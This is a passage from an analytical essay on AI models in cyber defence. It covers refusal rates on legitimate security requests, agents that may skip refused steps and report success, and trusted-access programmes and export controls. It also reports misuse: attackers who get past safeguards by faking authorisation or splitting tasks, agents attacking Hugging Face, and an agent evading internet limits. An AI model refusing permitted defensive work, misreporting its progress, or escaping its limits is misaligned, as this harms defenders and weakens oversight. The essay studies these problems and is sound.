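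Models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", against 11.2% of other requests. Campbell and colleagues found that a request's overall meaning predicted refusal better than the presence of such words. They trained one classifier to predict refusals from a numerical representation of each request's meaning, and another from attack words and claims of authorisation. They scored each by how often it ranked a refused request above an answered one, where guessing gives 0.5. The classifier based on meaning scored 0.83, and the other scored 0.57. The models seem to have learned to treat a broad range of meanings as close to harm. Much ordinary defensive work falls within that range, and an investigator can't move a request out of it just by choosing milder words.

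Stating authorisation made refusals more likely. Models refused 21.8% of requests in which students said, for example, that they were on the defending team, and 11.6% of other requests. The difference could arise because students mention their authority mainly when asking for something risky. To check, the researchers had the same requests rewritten without the claim, and the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. They suggest that models have learned to associate such claims with attackers, who often pretend to be security researchers. However, the one rewritten example they print also softens other words, so removing the claim may not explain the whole drop. Their most striking figure, a 50% refusal rate for requests that contained both attack words and a claim of authorisation, is weaker evidence because their percentages imply that there were only about ten such requests.

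The refusal rates are somewhat uncertain. A program identified refusals by searching for stock phrases, and three of the researchers checked 200 of the answers by hand. The program labelled 50% of those answers as refusals, while the researchers labelled only 35%. But the program also missed some refusals, and the sample evidently contained a far higher share of refusals than the full set, so it is too simple to call the reported rates upper bounds, as the researchers do. If the same errors occurred throughout, the overall rate would stay near 12%, while the rate for system hardening would fall from 43.8% to about 31%.

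It is also debatable whether a model should have answered every request. Campbell and colleagues count all of them as legitimate because of where they came from. The example they print asks for a program that tries default passwords on every web application in a network, to train a competition team. The student was honest, but the program would work equally well for an attacker, and a cautious human expert might also have asked a few questions first.

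All three models date from 2024, so their rates may not hold for the models of late 2026. The evidence on newer models consists of individual cases, which don't give a rate. In October 2026 attackers stole access keys from OpenCode, which makes an AI programming tool, and kept trying to get into its systems for 48 hours without a break. According to the Korean broadcaster SBS's *해킹 방어 돕던 AI, 악성코드 조사 들어가자 "협조 못해"*, the frontier models OpenCode used in its investigation helped at first but began to refuse once the team reached code that might be malicious. Infobae's *Hackers vulneraron OpenCode* (2026) reported that the problem ended when OpenAI admitted the company to a programme that gives verified defenders less restricted models. The letter *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* describes refusals when no attack was under way, after a team asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for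 security work that included a scan of its own software.

LeMagIT's *HugginFace montre comment les garde-fous des LLM nuisent à leur utilité* reports that some malware analysts also feel recent versions of Claude Opus have become more restrictive. It describes another analyst who gave a malware task to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which finished faster than the open-weight model she compared it with. Whether a defender meets a refusal depends on the model, the task and perhaps the point in the investigation, which makes planning harder. OpenCode's team had good reason to expect help from its models, which had already been helping.

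Refusals may do more harm when nobody is watching. A person who gets a refusal can rephrase the question, try another model or do the work by hand. Campbell and colleagues warn that an autonomous agent may instead skip the step and report that it has finished, though they did not test any agents. This risk matters for the utility because its monitoring service would run at night with nobody reading the intermediate results.

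### The safety penalty

In *The safety penalty*, David Bianco of Cisco Talos (2026) makes the fullest case that safeguards now hurt defenders. He argues that security teams have handed the thinking part of their work to a few AI providers, because most can't afford to build or run the models themselves. The "safety penalty" is the time these teams lose when safeguards meant to protect the general public block legitimate security work. Attackers avoid this delay because they can pick an open-weight model with fewer restrictions or strip the safety training out of one.

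Until recently, he says, the penalty was worth accepting because hosted frontier models were so much better than the alternatives. He thinks open-weight models have since closed most of the gap in reasoning while the newest frontier models have tighter safeguards, so defenders now accept more restrictions for a smaller advantage. He wants defenders to have "operational sovereignty", meaning the final say over what their AI may do, through either a fallback for when the main model refuses or a model that doesn't refuse. He also advises teams to measure how often their models refuse requests.

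Bianco uses Hugging Face as his main example and says switching models delayed its response. It presumably did, but Hugging Face never said by how much, and it still finished faster than it normally would have. His advice to count refusals seems sound regardless, because a team that doesn't count them won't know how much it relies on AI developers' permission until an incident.

One argument for the safeguards is that they also hinder attackers. Hugging Face itself wrote that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". According to SBS, AI companies say they must limit access to their strongest models to keep malicious users from exploiting the models' hacking skills. Jeff Crume, an IBM engineer quoted in IBM's *Can AI guardrails stop cyber threats?*, calls safeguards a losing battle that is still worth fighting. He concedes that some developers will add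 them and others won't.

How much safeguards hinder attackers depends on what attackers would use instead. If an open-weight model is nearly as good, a refusal by Claude delays a criminal group by an afternoon, and a prepared defender who switches to the same model also loses little. If the hosted model is far better, a refusal deprives both of a useful tool. Bianco's claim that the gap has mostly closed, if correct, weakens the case for safeguards, but it also means refusals do less harm to defenders who can run their own model. Small organisations like the utility can't switch, so refusals hurt them in both cases.

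Safeguards would be much easier to justify if they stopped attackers more reliably than defenders. Biasini's colleagues at Talos studied real prompts that attackers had sent to AI tools including Claude Code, Gemini and Codex. Most of the time, the attackers simply said they had permission, and the model complied. Campbell and colleagues found instead that claiming permission made refusal more likely. The two studies looked at different models and kinds of request, so both may be right. Anyone can claim permission, so it isn't surprising that the claim didn't help models tell defenders from attackers in either study.

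Biasini told IT Brew that he finds it hard "to see a path forward" that supports legitimate testers and shuts out criminals doing the same things. He also said that a team in the middle of an incident can't have a model refusing its requests. Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome* attributes part of the problem to how developers write refusal policies, which often ban whole topics, rely on users' stated intent, or list skills that count as offensive. Such policies block legitimate defensive work, yet an attacker can get around them by splitting a harmful job into innocent-looking pieces. Irregular proposes judging the content of a request instead. This might help with system hardening, where the content is plainly protective, but it would help less with an intruder's script, whose content is the same whoever sends it. In that case the developer needs to know who is asking, and some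 developers have begun to vet defenders for this reason.

### What developers can see

Developers of hosted models also help defenders by watching for misuse. A developer that monitors requests may notice an attack while it is still being prepared, before any trace of it appears in the victim's logs.

Anthropic reported such a case on 13 November 2025. It said a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002, had used its Claude Code tool for espionage against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial firms, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. According to the Ukrainian news agency УНІАН's *Розробники чат-бота Claude заявили про першу у світі кібератаку за допомогою ШІ*, Claude did 80–90% of the work, and people stepped in mainly to check and redirect it. The attackers had told Claude they worked for a security company and were running a test. They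 also split the operation into small tasks so that no single request revealed the operation's purpose.

Monitoring stopped this group where refusals had not. Anthropic blocked the accounts and notified the targets and the authorities. OSS Malta's *AI-Fueled Cyberattack* notes that Anthropic also used Claude to work out who was responsible, trace the stages of the attack and classify the stolen data. Hugging Face's staff needed to do similar work eight months later, but Anthropic's safeguards blocked much of it. Unlike the developer, an outside victim can't decide for itself whether its investigators count as legitimate users.

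Outsiders have had trouble assessing Anthropic's account. Thoughtworks' *Anthropic's AI espionage disclosure* notes critics' objection that Anthropic did not publish the technical traces other defenders would need to check the story or search their own networks for the same intruder. Critics also point out that AI companies stand to gain when businesses spend more on defence. They find it odd that state spies who want to stay hidden would send requests at a rate no human could manage. Thoughtworks still thinks dismissing Anthropic's report would be a mistake. The missing traces matter most for other defenders, because a warning to 30 named targets does not help anyone else the intruder attacks.

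This kind of monitoring covers only the developer's own service, so Anthropic can't see what somebody does with an open-weight model on a private machine or with another company's hosted model. A reckless developer may not look at all, and would have no reason to warn anyone if it did. Bans can also push attackers towards models that nobody monitors. Bianco writes that after frontier developers banned state-sponsored groups, the groups moved their research to self-hosted models. A careful developer's monitoring therefore stops some of the utility's attackers, but not those who chose their tools with more thought.

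A developer can miss what its own models are doing. OpenAI does not seem to have known at the time that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. Forlini, citing Reuters, writes that OpenAI realised only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and that OpenAI employees began to see signs of it in their systems over the following weekend. SiliconANGLE reports that by the time OpenAI got in touch, Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion on its own systems and was already reconstructing it with open-weight models.

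## Who decides which defenders may use the strongest models?

OpenCode's investigators got the help they needed only after OpenAI had verified their company. Under such arrangements, which developers call trusted access, vetted defenders get stronger models or looser safeguards than the public does. Anthropic runs a similar programme. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported in June that organisations had spent two months privately lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, its strongest model.

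Before the vendor of the pump software can use such a model on its login code, the developer has to decide whether outsiders may use the model at all, whom to admit, what to charge, which requests the safeguards will allow, which countries to serve, and how much help to give. A bad decision on any of these can undo the benefit of the others. Free access, for example, is no use to a vendor in a country the developer won't serve, and little use to a vendor with nobody to check the findings.

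### Project Glasswing and its successor

When Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, it withheld Mythos Preview from the public because it first wanted safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. It instead gave access to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic chose the launch partners itself but invited open-source maintainers to apply through an existing programme.

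Anthropic promised partners up to $100 million in credits for running the model. After that, they would pay $25 for every million tokens (words or fragments of words) the model read and $125 for every million it wrote. A scan that reads ten million tokens and writes one million would therefore cost $375. A software vendor could afford one such scan, but a harness like Cloudflare's, which runs dozens of agents, uses far more tokens. Anthropic also gave $4 million in cash to open-source security organisations.

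On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so in Project Glasswing. The new members are based in more than 15 countries and greatly increase the representation of power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got access. A successful attack on the code of any of them could be catastrophic, and Anthropic estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The water utility serves only thirty thousand people, so its vendor would qualify only if a great many other utilities used the same program. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to name the new members, so outsiders can't check how it applied its rule.

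Access widened again on 21 August, when Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that Mythos 5, the successor model, was available in the company's scanning product, Claude Security, and would soon be in partner companies' tools. This matters for small organisations, which are more likely to buy a security product than to run a model themselves. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) noted that Anthropic also set up a $35 million fund for open-source security, which it pays out as Claude credits.

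Then on 6 October Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which until then had offered a single level of access to less capable models. Glasswing members move to the top tier of the new version. The terms as of 2 December are in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026):

| Tier | Who may apply | Main work covered | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming suspected flaws | No default limit | Two days |
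| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Up to 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 | None |

All three tiers include the Mythos models. The tier determines which requests the safeguards allow, so Anthropic now restricts what users can do with the models more than who can use them. The vendor's engineer, whose request for a demonstration of the login flaw ran into the filters, could apply for Defense Access and would probably get the demonstration, though Anthropic warns that approved users may still meet some refusals. Defense Access also covers the work that Hugging Face and OpenCode were trying to do. But two days is a long wait during a break-in (the attack on OpenCode lasted 48 hours), so a team needs to apply before one starts.

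Approval covers a company's own code and systems, so a security firm that wants to use the model for the water utility needs separate approval for each service it sells. In October Anthropic accepted applications only for managed services, in which the firm's staff run the model and review everything the customer receives. That ruled out a service that monitors the pumps' network overnight with no staff reviewing its output. By December Anthropic had also opened applications for defensive products whose customers can't direct the model or see its raw output, which might include automated monitoring.

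Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access, the top tier, in collaboration with the US government, although existing Glasswing members don't need fresh approval for current models. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gave several reasons why Anthropic might turn an organisation away at any tier. Anthropic may be unable to verify who the applicant is. It also considers the laws where the applicant operates, whether somebody could compel the applicant to hand over access, and whether the applicant's customers are mainly military, intelligence or police. An honest defender can be rejected for any of the last three reasons.

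Anthropic may also narrow or withdraw access after granting it, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that breaks its policies. For a time in June 2026, a US government directive took this decision away from Anthropic.

### OpenAI's tiers

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, launched early in 2026, verifies users and gives them more access as they prove more about themselves. In April, when about 40 organisations had access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview by Axios's count, OpenAI added tiers to the programme and gave users in the highest one GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on sensitive security tasks. Axios's *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described both companies as responding to similar risks, with OpenAI spreading its tools more widely among defenders while trying to keep criminals out.

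The programme now belongs to Daybreak, OpenAI's wider set of security models, tools and partnerships. In August OpenAI gave Daybreak two access tiers. Members of Daybreak Blue use general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol to find flaws, review code, analyse malware, respond to incidents and check patches, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*. Daybreak Red adds GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained for security work that refuses fewer risky requests. It is open only to what OpenAI calls trusted customer partners, according to UC Today's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak With GPT-5.6-Cyber as Autonomous Threats Grow*. Complaints had been growing before this, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had been getting high refusal rates across frontier models.

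The two companies draw the line between tiers in different places. OpenAI puts exploit validation, which means proving that an attack on a flaw works, in its Red tier, while Anthropic puts vulnerability validation in its lowest tier. The vendor's engineer might therefore get a demonstration from Claude with basic verification but need stricter approval to get the same demonstration from OpenAI's model.

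Applicants for Daybreak must supply extra identification and describe their professional use. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says that these checks are not expected to prevent all misuse, and that the company relies on its other safeguards to catch some of what they miss. As of August, members could work on systems they owned, operated or had explicit authorisation to test, but OpenAI told them not to use Daybreak for customer-facing products. A separate partner programme lets approved security companies such as Cisco and Cloudflare build OpenAI's cyber capabilities into what they sell, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*.

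Like Anthropic, OpenAI has subsidised defenders' use of its models and given them practical help, but on a smaller scale. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* committed $10 million in credits, aimed at teams with a proven record of fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. Patch the Planet, its project with the security firm Trail of Bits, finds and fixes flaws in open-source software so that the maintainers don't have to run anything themselves.

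OpenAI became more restrictive with GPT-6 Astra. Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* reported that in August the company was slowing the model's development because of its advances in hacking. In September OpenAI released a public version that refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities. OpenAI said it planned to loosen the safeguards later through Daybreak. Most defenders OpenAI had already verified therefore had to wait for its strongest model too.

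### Differential access

Both programmes resemble an earlier idea called "differential access", which means shaping who can use AI's cyber abilities so that defenders gain more than attackers. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) say in *Beyond Glasswing* that they coined the term in a May 2025 report. That report proposed a small, trusted coalition between AI developers and organisations such as Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation. All three organisations joined Glasswing eleven months later.

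The 2025 framework takes a developer through a series of steps. The developer rates its model on a scale from no cyber skill at all to that of a well-resourced state, and goes by the highest score in any area. It picks a goal, for instance fewer flaws in widely used open-source libraries. It then rates possible defenders on how much harm would follow if attackers got into their systems, and on how safely and competently they could use the model. The result points to one of three approaches:

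- *Promote Access* suits lower-risk abilities. The developer releases them openly or actively encourages defenders to adopt them, with early access or money.
- *Manage Access* suits the middle of the range. The developer checks identities, sets up tiers and watches how people use the model.
- *Deny by Default* suits the most dangerous abilities. Only a few defenders get in, under strict security, or the developer runs the model for them. At the extreme, nobody but the developer and governments can use it.

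Daybreak is a clear case of Manage Access. Glasswing in April was somewhere between that and Deny by Default.

The framework also sorts defenders into three types. Keystone defenders, such as makers of operating systems and security products, protect everyone who uses their software. Low-maturity critical actors, such as the water utility, run essential services but have little security expertise. The third type is people, such as independent security researchers, whose own systems matter less but whose work strengthens other people's defences. A developer that admits only organisations able to use a powerful model safely will start with keystone defenders, so at first the utility can benefit only through them.

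All of this is advice to developers, and it depends on their willingness to follow it. The framework recommends giving defenders an advantage even under Deny by Default, but it cannot enforce this. A developer that kept its best model for its own programmers would break no rule, and the vendor would have nobody to appeal to. Anthropic and OpenAI have commercial reasons to cooperate, since security teams are paying customers, and their conduct in 2026 suggests that they also want to. That is decent evidence about two companies in one year, but little evidence about how a developer ahead of them in 2028 would act, or how these two would act if helping defenders became expensive.

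The framework also requires companies to judge whose failure would hurt society most, which is normally a government's job. It makes approved users targets, because criminals who can't get into the programme have a strong motive to steal their logins.

### Those whom access would not help

In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) use "trailing-edge" for organisations that lag in security because they rely on old software, staff security posts badly and install patches late. Leading-edge organisations, such as the biggest technology companies, take the risk seriously and can change their defences quickly. Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login), and 19% had given staff any security training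 in the past year.

The figure for two-factor authentication matters for trusted access because Anthropic requires multi-factor authentication even for its lowest tier, and from 15 December 2026 it requires a kind that resists phishing. The survey includes many businesses that would never want a flaw-finding model, so it doesn't show how many real applicants would fail. But the requirement works against organisations with the weakest security, which are often the ones most in need of help. Anthropic can hardly drop it, because a stolen account with loosened safeguards would be very valuable to a criminal.

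Murphy and Stone think trailing-edge organisations had some reason to spend little on security. Skilled attackers were scarce and most firms were not worth their time, so a company that spent little usually got away with it. AI makes each further attack cheaper, so that reasoning no longer holds. They also draw on a 2019 analysis by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe of what happens when attacker and defender both invest more. At low levels of investment, the attacker gains, because the defender probably hasn't found whichever flaw the attacker finds. At high levels, the defender gains, because it can find nearly all the flaws. If that is right, giving the same model to everyone would help the defenders of well-protected systems and the attackers of badly protected ones.

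Ee and Kraprayoon apply the term to hospitals, utilities and port authorities. Before a regulated hospital can use a new tool, it needs people who know its systems well enough to connect the tool without interrupting care and to supervise it, and training them takes years. The water utility's technicians are in the same position, and they would have no source code to scan with Mythos 5. Security vendors have little reason to build products for such a small and scattered market, so Ee and Kraprayoon don't expect the market to solve this in time.

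Small open-source maintainers can now get access more easily because Anthropic lets them apply for Defense Access as individuals, with a photo of a passport and perhaps a live selfie. But curl's maintainers were already close to their limit from reading AI-written reports, and a better model would bring them more reports. Volunteers would still have to spend their evenings deciding whether patches are right, since credits pay only for computing time.

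Another drawback of credits is that recipients can spend them only with the company that issued them. In Cybernews' *Reddit cybersecurity pros fear Anthropic’s AI plan could hollow out cyber*, one security professional predicts that Anthropic will make everyone dependent on free tools and then raise prices. Anonymous Reddit comments are not evidence of Anthropic's intentions, but a team that has built its routine around one company's model would find even an unplanned price rise hard to refuse.

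Governments have more staff than volunteers do, but they have security concerns of their own. India's computer emergency agency, CERT-In, was a candidate for Mythos access in June and had received it by November. India got past the barriers of admission, price and geography, but it still can't make full use of the model. According to The Indian Express' *Centre’s key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model*, the agency is running only small, controlled tests because it doesn't want to expose sensitive government and infrastructure data to a model on somebody else's servers. The newspaper also cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic was helping the US National Security Agency use Mythos for offensive operations. It doesn't say that this influenced CERT-In, but any foreign government would have to consider it before uploading a list of its own weaknesses.

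Ee and Kraprayoon model their remedy on Operation Warp Speed, the American government's programme to develop and deliver Covid-19 vaccines. Governments would begin with triage. They could choose defenders with many customers, such as security companies and cloud providers, or those whose failure would have serious consequences, such as operators of power, water, transport and communications. The next step is translation, which means turning a raw model into a tool that works in a water plant, for example. National laboratories would supply digital copies of control systems, so that a mistake during testing does not stop real pumps. The US health research agency ARPA-H already funds similar work for hospitals, with more than $40 million for automated tools that find and patch flaws. The last step is distribution, in which engineers would work inside the utility until the tool runs.

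This seems to me the most realistic plan for the water utility, because it starts from what the technicians lack. The utility would still depend on frontier developers for the models and computing power needed in each round of improvement. Fewer organisations would need a developer's approval, since one security company could be admitted on behalf of a thousand utilities, but all thousand would lose the tool if that company lost its access.

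### Narrow or wide?

The best argument for narrow access is that a few organisations write the software everyone else uses. When the maintainers of Linux fix a flaw, the fix can reach most of the world's servers without the people who run them needing a frontier model. Each additional user adds less protection than the one before, and another account that a criminal could steal. People already find flaws faster than they fix them, so thousands of new searchers might mainly add to the backlog. Anthropic said in June that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release.

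People who want wide access can answer that much software is not shared in this way. Murphy and Stone point out that customers of the big technology companies often run enough homegrown software to need defences of their own. No Glasswing partner has a reason to scan the pump program, but its vendor does. The queue argument applies only weakly to the vendor, because its staff would be fixing their own code.

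Timing is another argument for wider access. Anthropic expected other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months of June, possibly without safeguards. However much protection that head start gives, a defender who spends it on a waiting list gets none. Anthropic, the main practitioner of narrow access, concluded that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, so it defended narrow access only as a temporary measure.

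Supporters of narrow access reply that early mistakes can't be undone. If a criminal group with a convincing company registration gets access before anyone has patched the important flaws, it has the model when it can do the most damage, and OpenAI admits that its checks won't stop everyone. Supporters of wide access can respond that verification still helps when it fails to keep someone out. A criminal who uses a verified account leaves an identity and a record of requests, as long as the developer keeps the data and someone looks at it. Both companies also withhold the riskiest tasks from their lower tiers, so someone posing as a defender in the lowest tier gets less than the full model.

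I find the case for narrow access convincing for the first few months after a big jump in ability, and for widely shared software. After that it gets weaker every month, and the companies' behaviour fits this. In April, Anthropic gave access to about 50 chosen organisations, but by October an individual could apply by filling in a form. OpenAI, which advocates wide distribution, at first limited Astra's full cyber abilities to a small group. The two companies now disagree more about how quickly to relax restrictions than about whether to have them.

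Neither company has an answer to Buterin's objection that such systems sort people by credentials and nationality. The objection is much weaker against Defense Access, which an individual with a passport can apply for, than against Specialized Access, where a foreign electric utility needs a review that involves the US government. Even if that utility has an excellent security team and millions of people rely on its grid, it can do very little to improve its chances of approval.

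## What happens when access is withdrawn, and can it be guaranteed?

A foreign utility that can't get approval at least knows in advance that it must manage without the model, but a defender who loses a model it already uses may have no other plan. The vendor of the pump software might lose it halfway through a scan, or the firm that watches the utility's network might have cut its night shift because a model now reads the logs. In June 2026, many defenders abruptly lost Anthropic's newest models because of a US government order that Anthropic opposed.

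### Nineteen days in June

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order covered Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted Glasswing partners.

- 9 June: Anthropic releases both models.
- 12 June: At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on a Friday, Anthropic receives an order from the US Commerce Department to suspend access for all foreign nationals. It switches both models off for everyone.
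- 26 June: Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick writes that Anthropic may give Mythos 5 back to "certain trusted partners", as The Next Web's *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a small group* (2026) reported.
- 30 June: The government lifts the controls on both models.
- 1 July: Fable 5 returns for users worldwide. Mythos 5 is back only for a set of American organisations.

The order was an export control, a legal limit on what a country's companies may supply to foreigners. it-daily's *U.S. Export Controls on AI Models Escalate* calls it the first known US export control applied directly to an AI model, since earlier ones had covered hardware such as chips. Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) notes that it applied to foreigners both abroad and in the United States, including Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. The government acted after learning that researchers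 had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

The ban on foreigners shut down Fable 5 for everyone, including any American engineers at the vendor, because it took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide, advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to identify foreign nationals. A developer with such controls could obey the next order without cutting off Americans. But the controls would probably also make an order easier to issue and leave in place, because the complaints would come mostly from abroad.

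Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that a narrow weakness in a model's safeguards was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic said that if the government applied the same standard to all frontier developers, they would essentially have to stop releasing models. But it repeated its view that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process.

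It is hard to see why the order had to include Mythos 5. Its users were vetted and already had looser safeguards, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards gave them little new. The government may have had other reasons, such as keeping Mythos 5 from Anthropic's foreign partners, but its letter gave no details of the security concern. When the government began to ease the order, it cleared Mythos 5 for American defenders first, while the public model stayed off for several more days.

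### Who lost what

Fable 5's users lost only that model and kept the rest of Anthropic's service, including Claude Opus 4.8. *The Anthropic episode*, a commentary from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, stresses this in response to those who saw the order as a kill switch for Europe. The vendor could have resumed its scan the same evening with Opus 4.8, which is weaker but was probably good enough for code that nobody had scanned before.

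Many Glasswing members had a better fallback. About 200 organisations had access to Mythos Preview, the model from April, and some kept it, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, citing Bloomberg. Only Cisco and the industrial security specialist Dragos confirmed this by name. Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos* explains that the order did not name Mythos Preview and that Anthropic did not clarify who could keep it. It is therefore unknown how many organisations kept access.

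In The Next Web's view, Anthropic was deciding case by case, and the result followed the export rule, with American security firms given access and a European agency denied it. That is plausible, but it rests on very few named cases. The American firms also kept a tool they were already using, while the European agency lost an invitation to use a model it had never had. At least one American body also seems to have done worse than Cisco.

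That body was the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage for the United States and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) relied on two anonymous sources. One said some of the agency's analysts had learned they would lose Mythos, and the other said the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under prior arrangements. An official quoted second-hand said NSA staff who carry out test attacks had lost Mythos because their authority to use it came through Project Glasswing. Nobody has explained why a place in Glasswing preserved Cisco's access to a Mythos model but not theirs. If the reports are right, an order issued for national security took a security tool away from the NSA.

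The European agency was ENISA, which supports cybersecurity across the EU. Anthropic had proposed in late May to give ENISA access to Mythos, but after the order the agency learned that it would not get it. On 1 July the European Commission said that the invitation "has not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) instead lists ENISA among the organisations that already had access and were cut off, but the Commission's account is more likely to be right.

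ENISA eventually got Mythos 5, about three months late according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. The export order caused only part of the delay, as the two sides also spent months arguing about the nature and scope of the access. By the time ENISA began testing, Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which the agency did not receive. According to an unnamed insider, the UK's AI Security Institute didn't get it either, although it had been one of the first bodies outside the United States to test the original Mythos.

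Government agencies, banks and businesses in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand temporarily lost access, it-daily reports, even though these countries are close allies of the United States and share intelligence with it through the Five Eyes alliance. The British prime minister's office asked the White House for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web.

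### Can a willing developer be stopped?

Anthropic wanted to keep serving defenders and said so publicly, but it still had to stop providing its newest models. Its willingness to cooperate was not enough, because defenders depend on both the developer and the government that has authority over it. An American vendor can easily overlook its dependence on the government because it does not normally have to ask the Commerce Department for anything.

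Anthropic's existing dispute with the Trump administration is at most part of the explanation for the order, because OpenAI had no comparable dispute and came under similar pressure. Kahn reports that some people in the industry saw the order as further punishment for Anthropic, while others thought the company had brought it on itself by advertising how dangerous its model was. Either explanation would be a reason not to generalise, since the order would then be a matter of one company's relations with one government. But OpenAI limited the release of its own flagship model on the day Lutnick cleared Mythos 5, and the administration approved that model's first users customer by customer, according to The Next Web.

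A defender's own government can also cut off access while the developer is still selling, as happened earlier in the dispute. In February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused the Pentagon's contract terms. In early March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which barred defence contractors from using its models on government contracts. A vendor that sold its remote-access program to both the town and the navy would have had to avoid using Claude on the navy's version. The ban can't have been complete, though, since the NSA is part of the Pentagon and evidently had Mythos in June.

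### OpenAI in August and September

Defenders can also lose access through an administrative mistake. On 19 August 2026, users of OpenAI's Daybreak Blue tier found that they had lost access to it. In a thread on OpenAI's user forum, *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account* (2026), one wrote that he had had access for more than a month, and another that he had lost it after a day. Several said they had received no warning.

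OpenAI confirmed the removals on its help pages, saying that it had corrected a technical issue in its verification process and removed access from the affected individual accounts. It apologised for what it called its own error. This wording suggests that the process had approved people whom OpenAI had not properly checked, although most users in the thread assumed that a fault had cancelled valid approvals. OpenAI said that the removals affected "a limited set of users" but gave no number. It treats organisations separately from individuals, and nothing in its notice suggests that companies lost access.

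OpenAI asked the affected users to verify themselves again to regain access, but warned that this would not guarantee approval. Its support staff could not override or explain a result, and the programme had no appeals. Several people in the thread said the new check rejected them, and one said he could no longer start it after three failed attempts. These accounts are unverified and come from people with a grievance, some of whom may not have met the requirements in force by then. But they are consistent with OpenAI's own description of the process, in which nobody an applicant can reach has the authority to correct a mistake.

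Users can also lose access through a lapse of their own. According to a later version of the help page, OpenAI may end an individual's approval if the account no longer has a qualifying hardware security key, a small device that proves the owner's identity at login. The rule is sensible for accounts with loosened safeguards, but a volunteer who lost the key during a break-in would have to restore access while the attack continued.

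A developer's own caution could also interrupt access. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a training run got around the limits on its internet access. OpenAI stopped that run and then decided to "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, as quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Inference means running a finished model, and tool use includes opening files and executing code. A harness like Cloudflare's consists almost entirely of tool use, so if the pause covered outside customers, their flaw-hunting on those models would have stopped.

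OpenAI didn't say in its quoted statement whether the September pause interrupted outside defensive work, and neither it nor any defender seems to have publicly reported an interruption. There is some reason to think there wasn't one, since the gap was in OpenAI's training environment. OpenAI had also paused inference after the attack on Hugging Face in July, and it described that pause as applying to its research clusters, the computers on which it develops and tests models. The September pause may also have been internal. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* counted it as the company's second pause in development within three months, so defenders who rely on OpenAI should expect more pauses.

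A safety pause differs from the June order because a defender may have good reason to want it. If a developer has just found that its model evades its restrictions, the utility's monitoring firm shouldn't be running that model on the network that controls the pumps. The defence stops in both cases, but pressing the developer to restore access during a safety pause would be a mistake.

### How much harm did it do?

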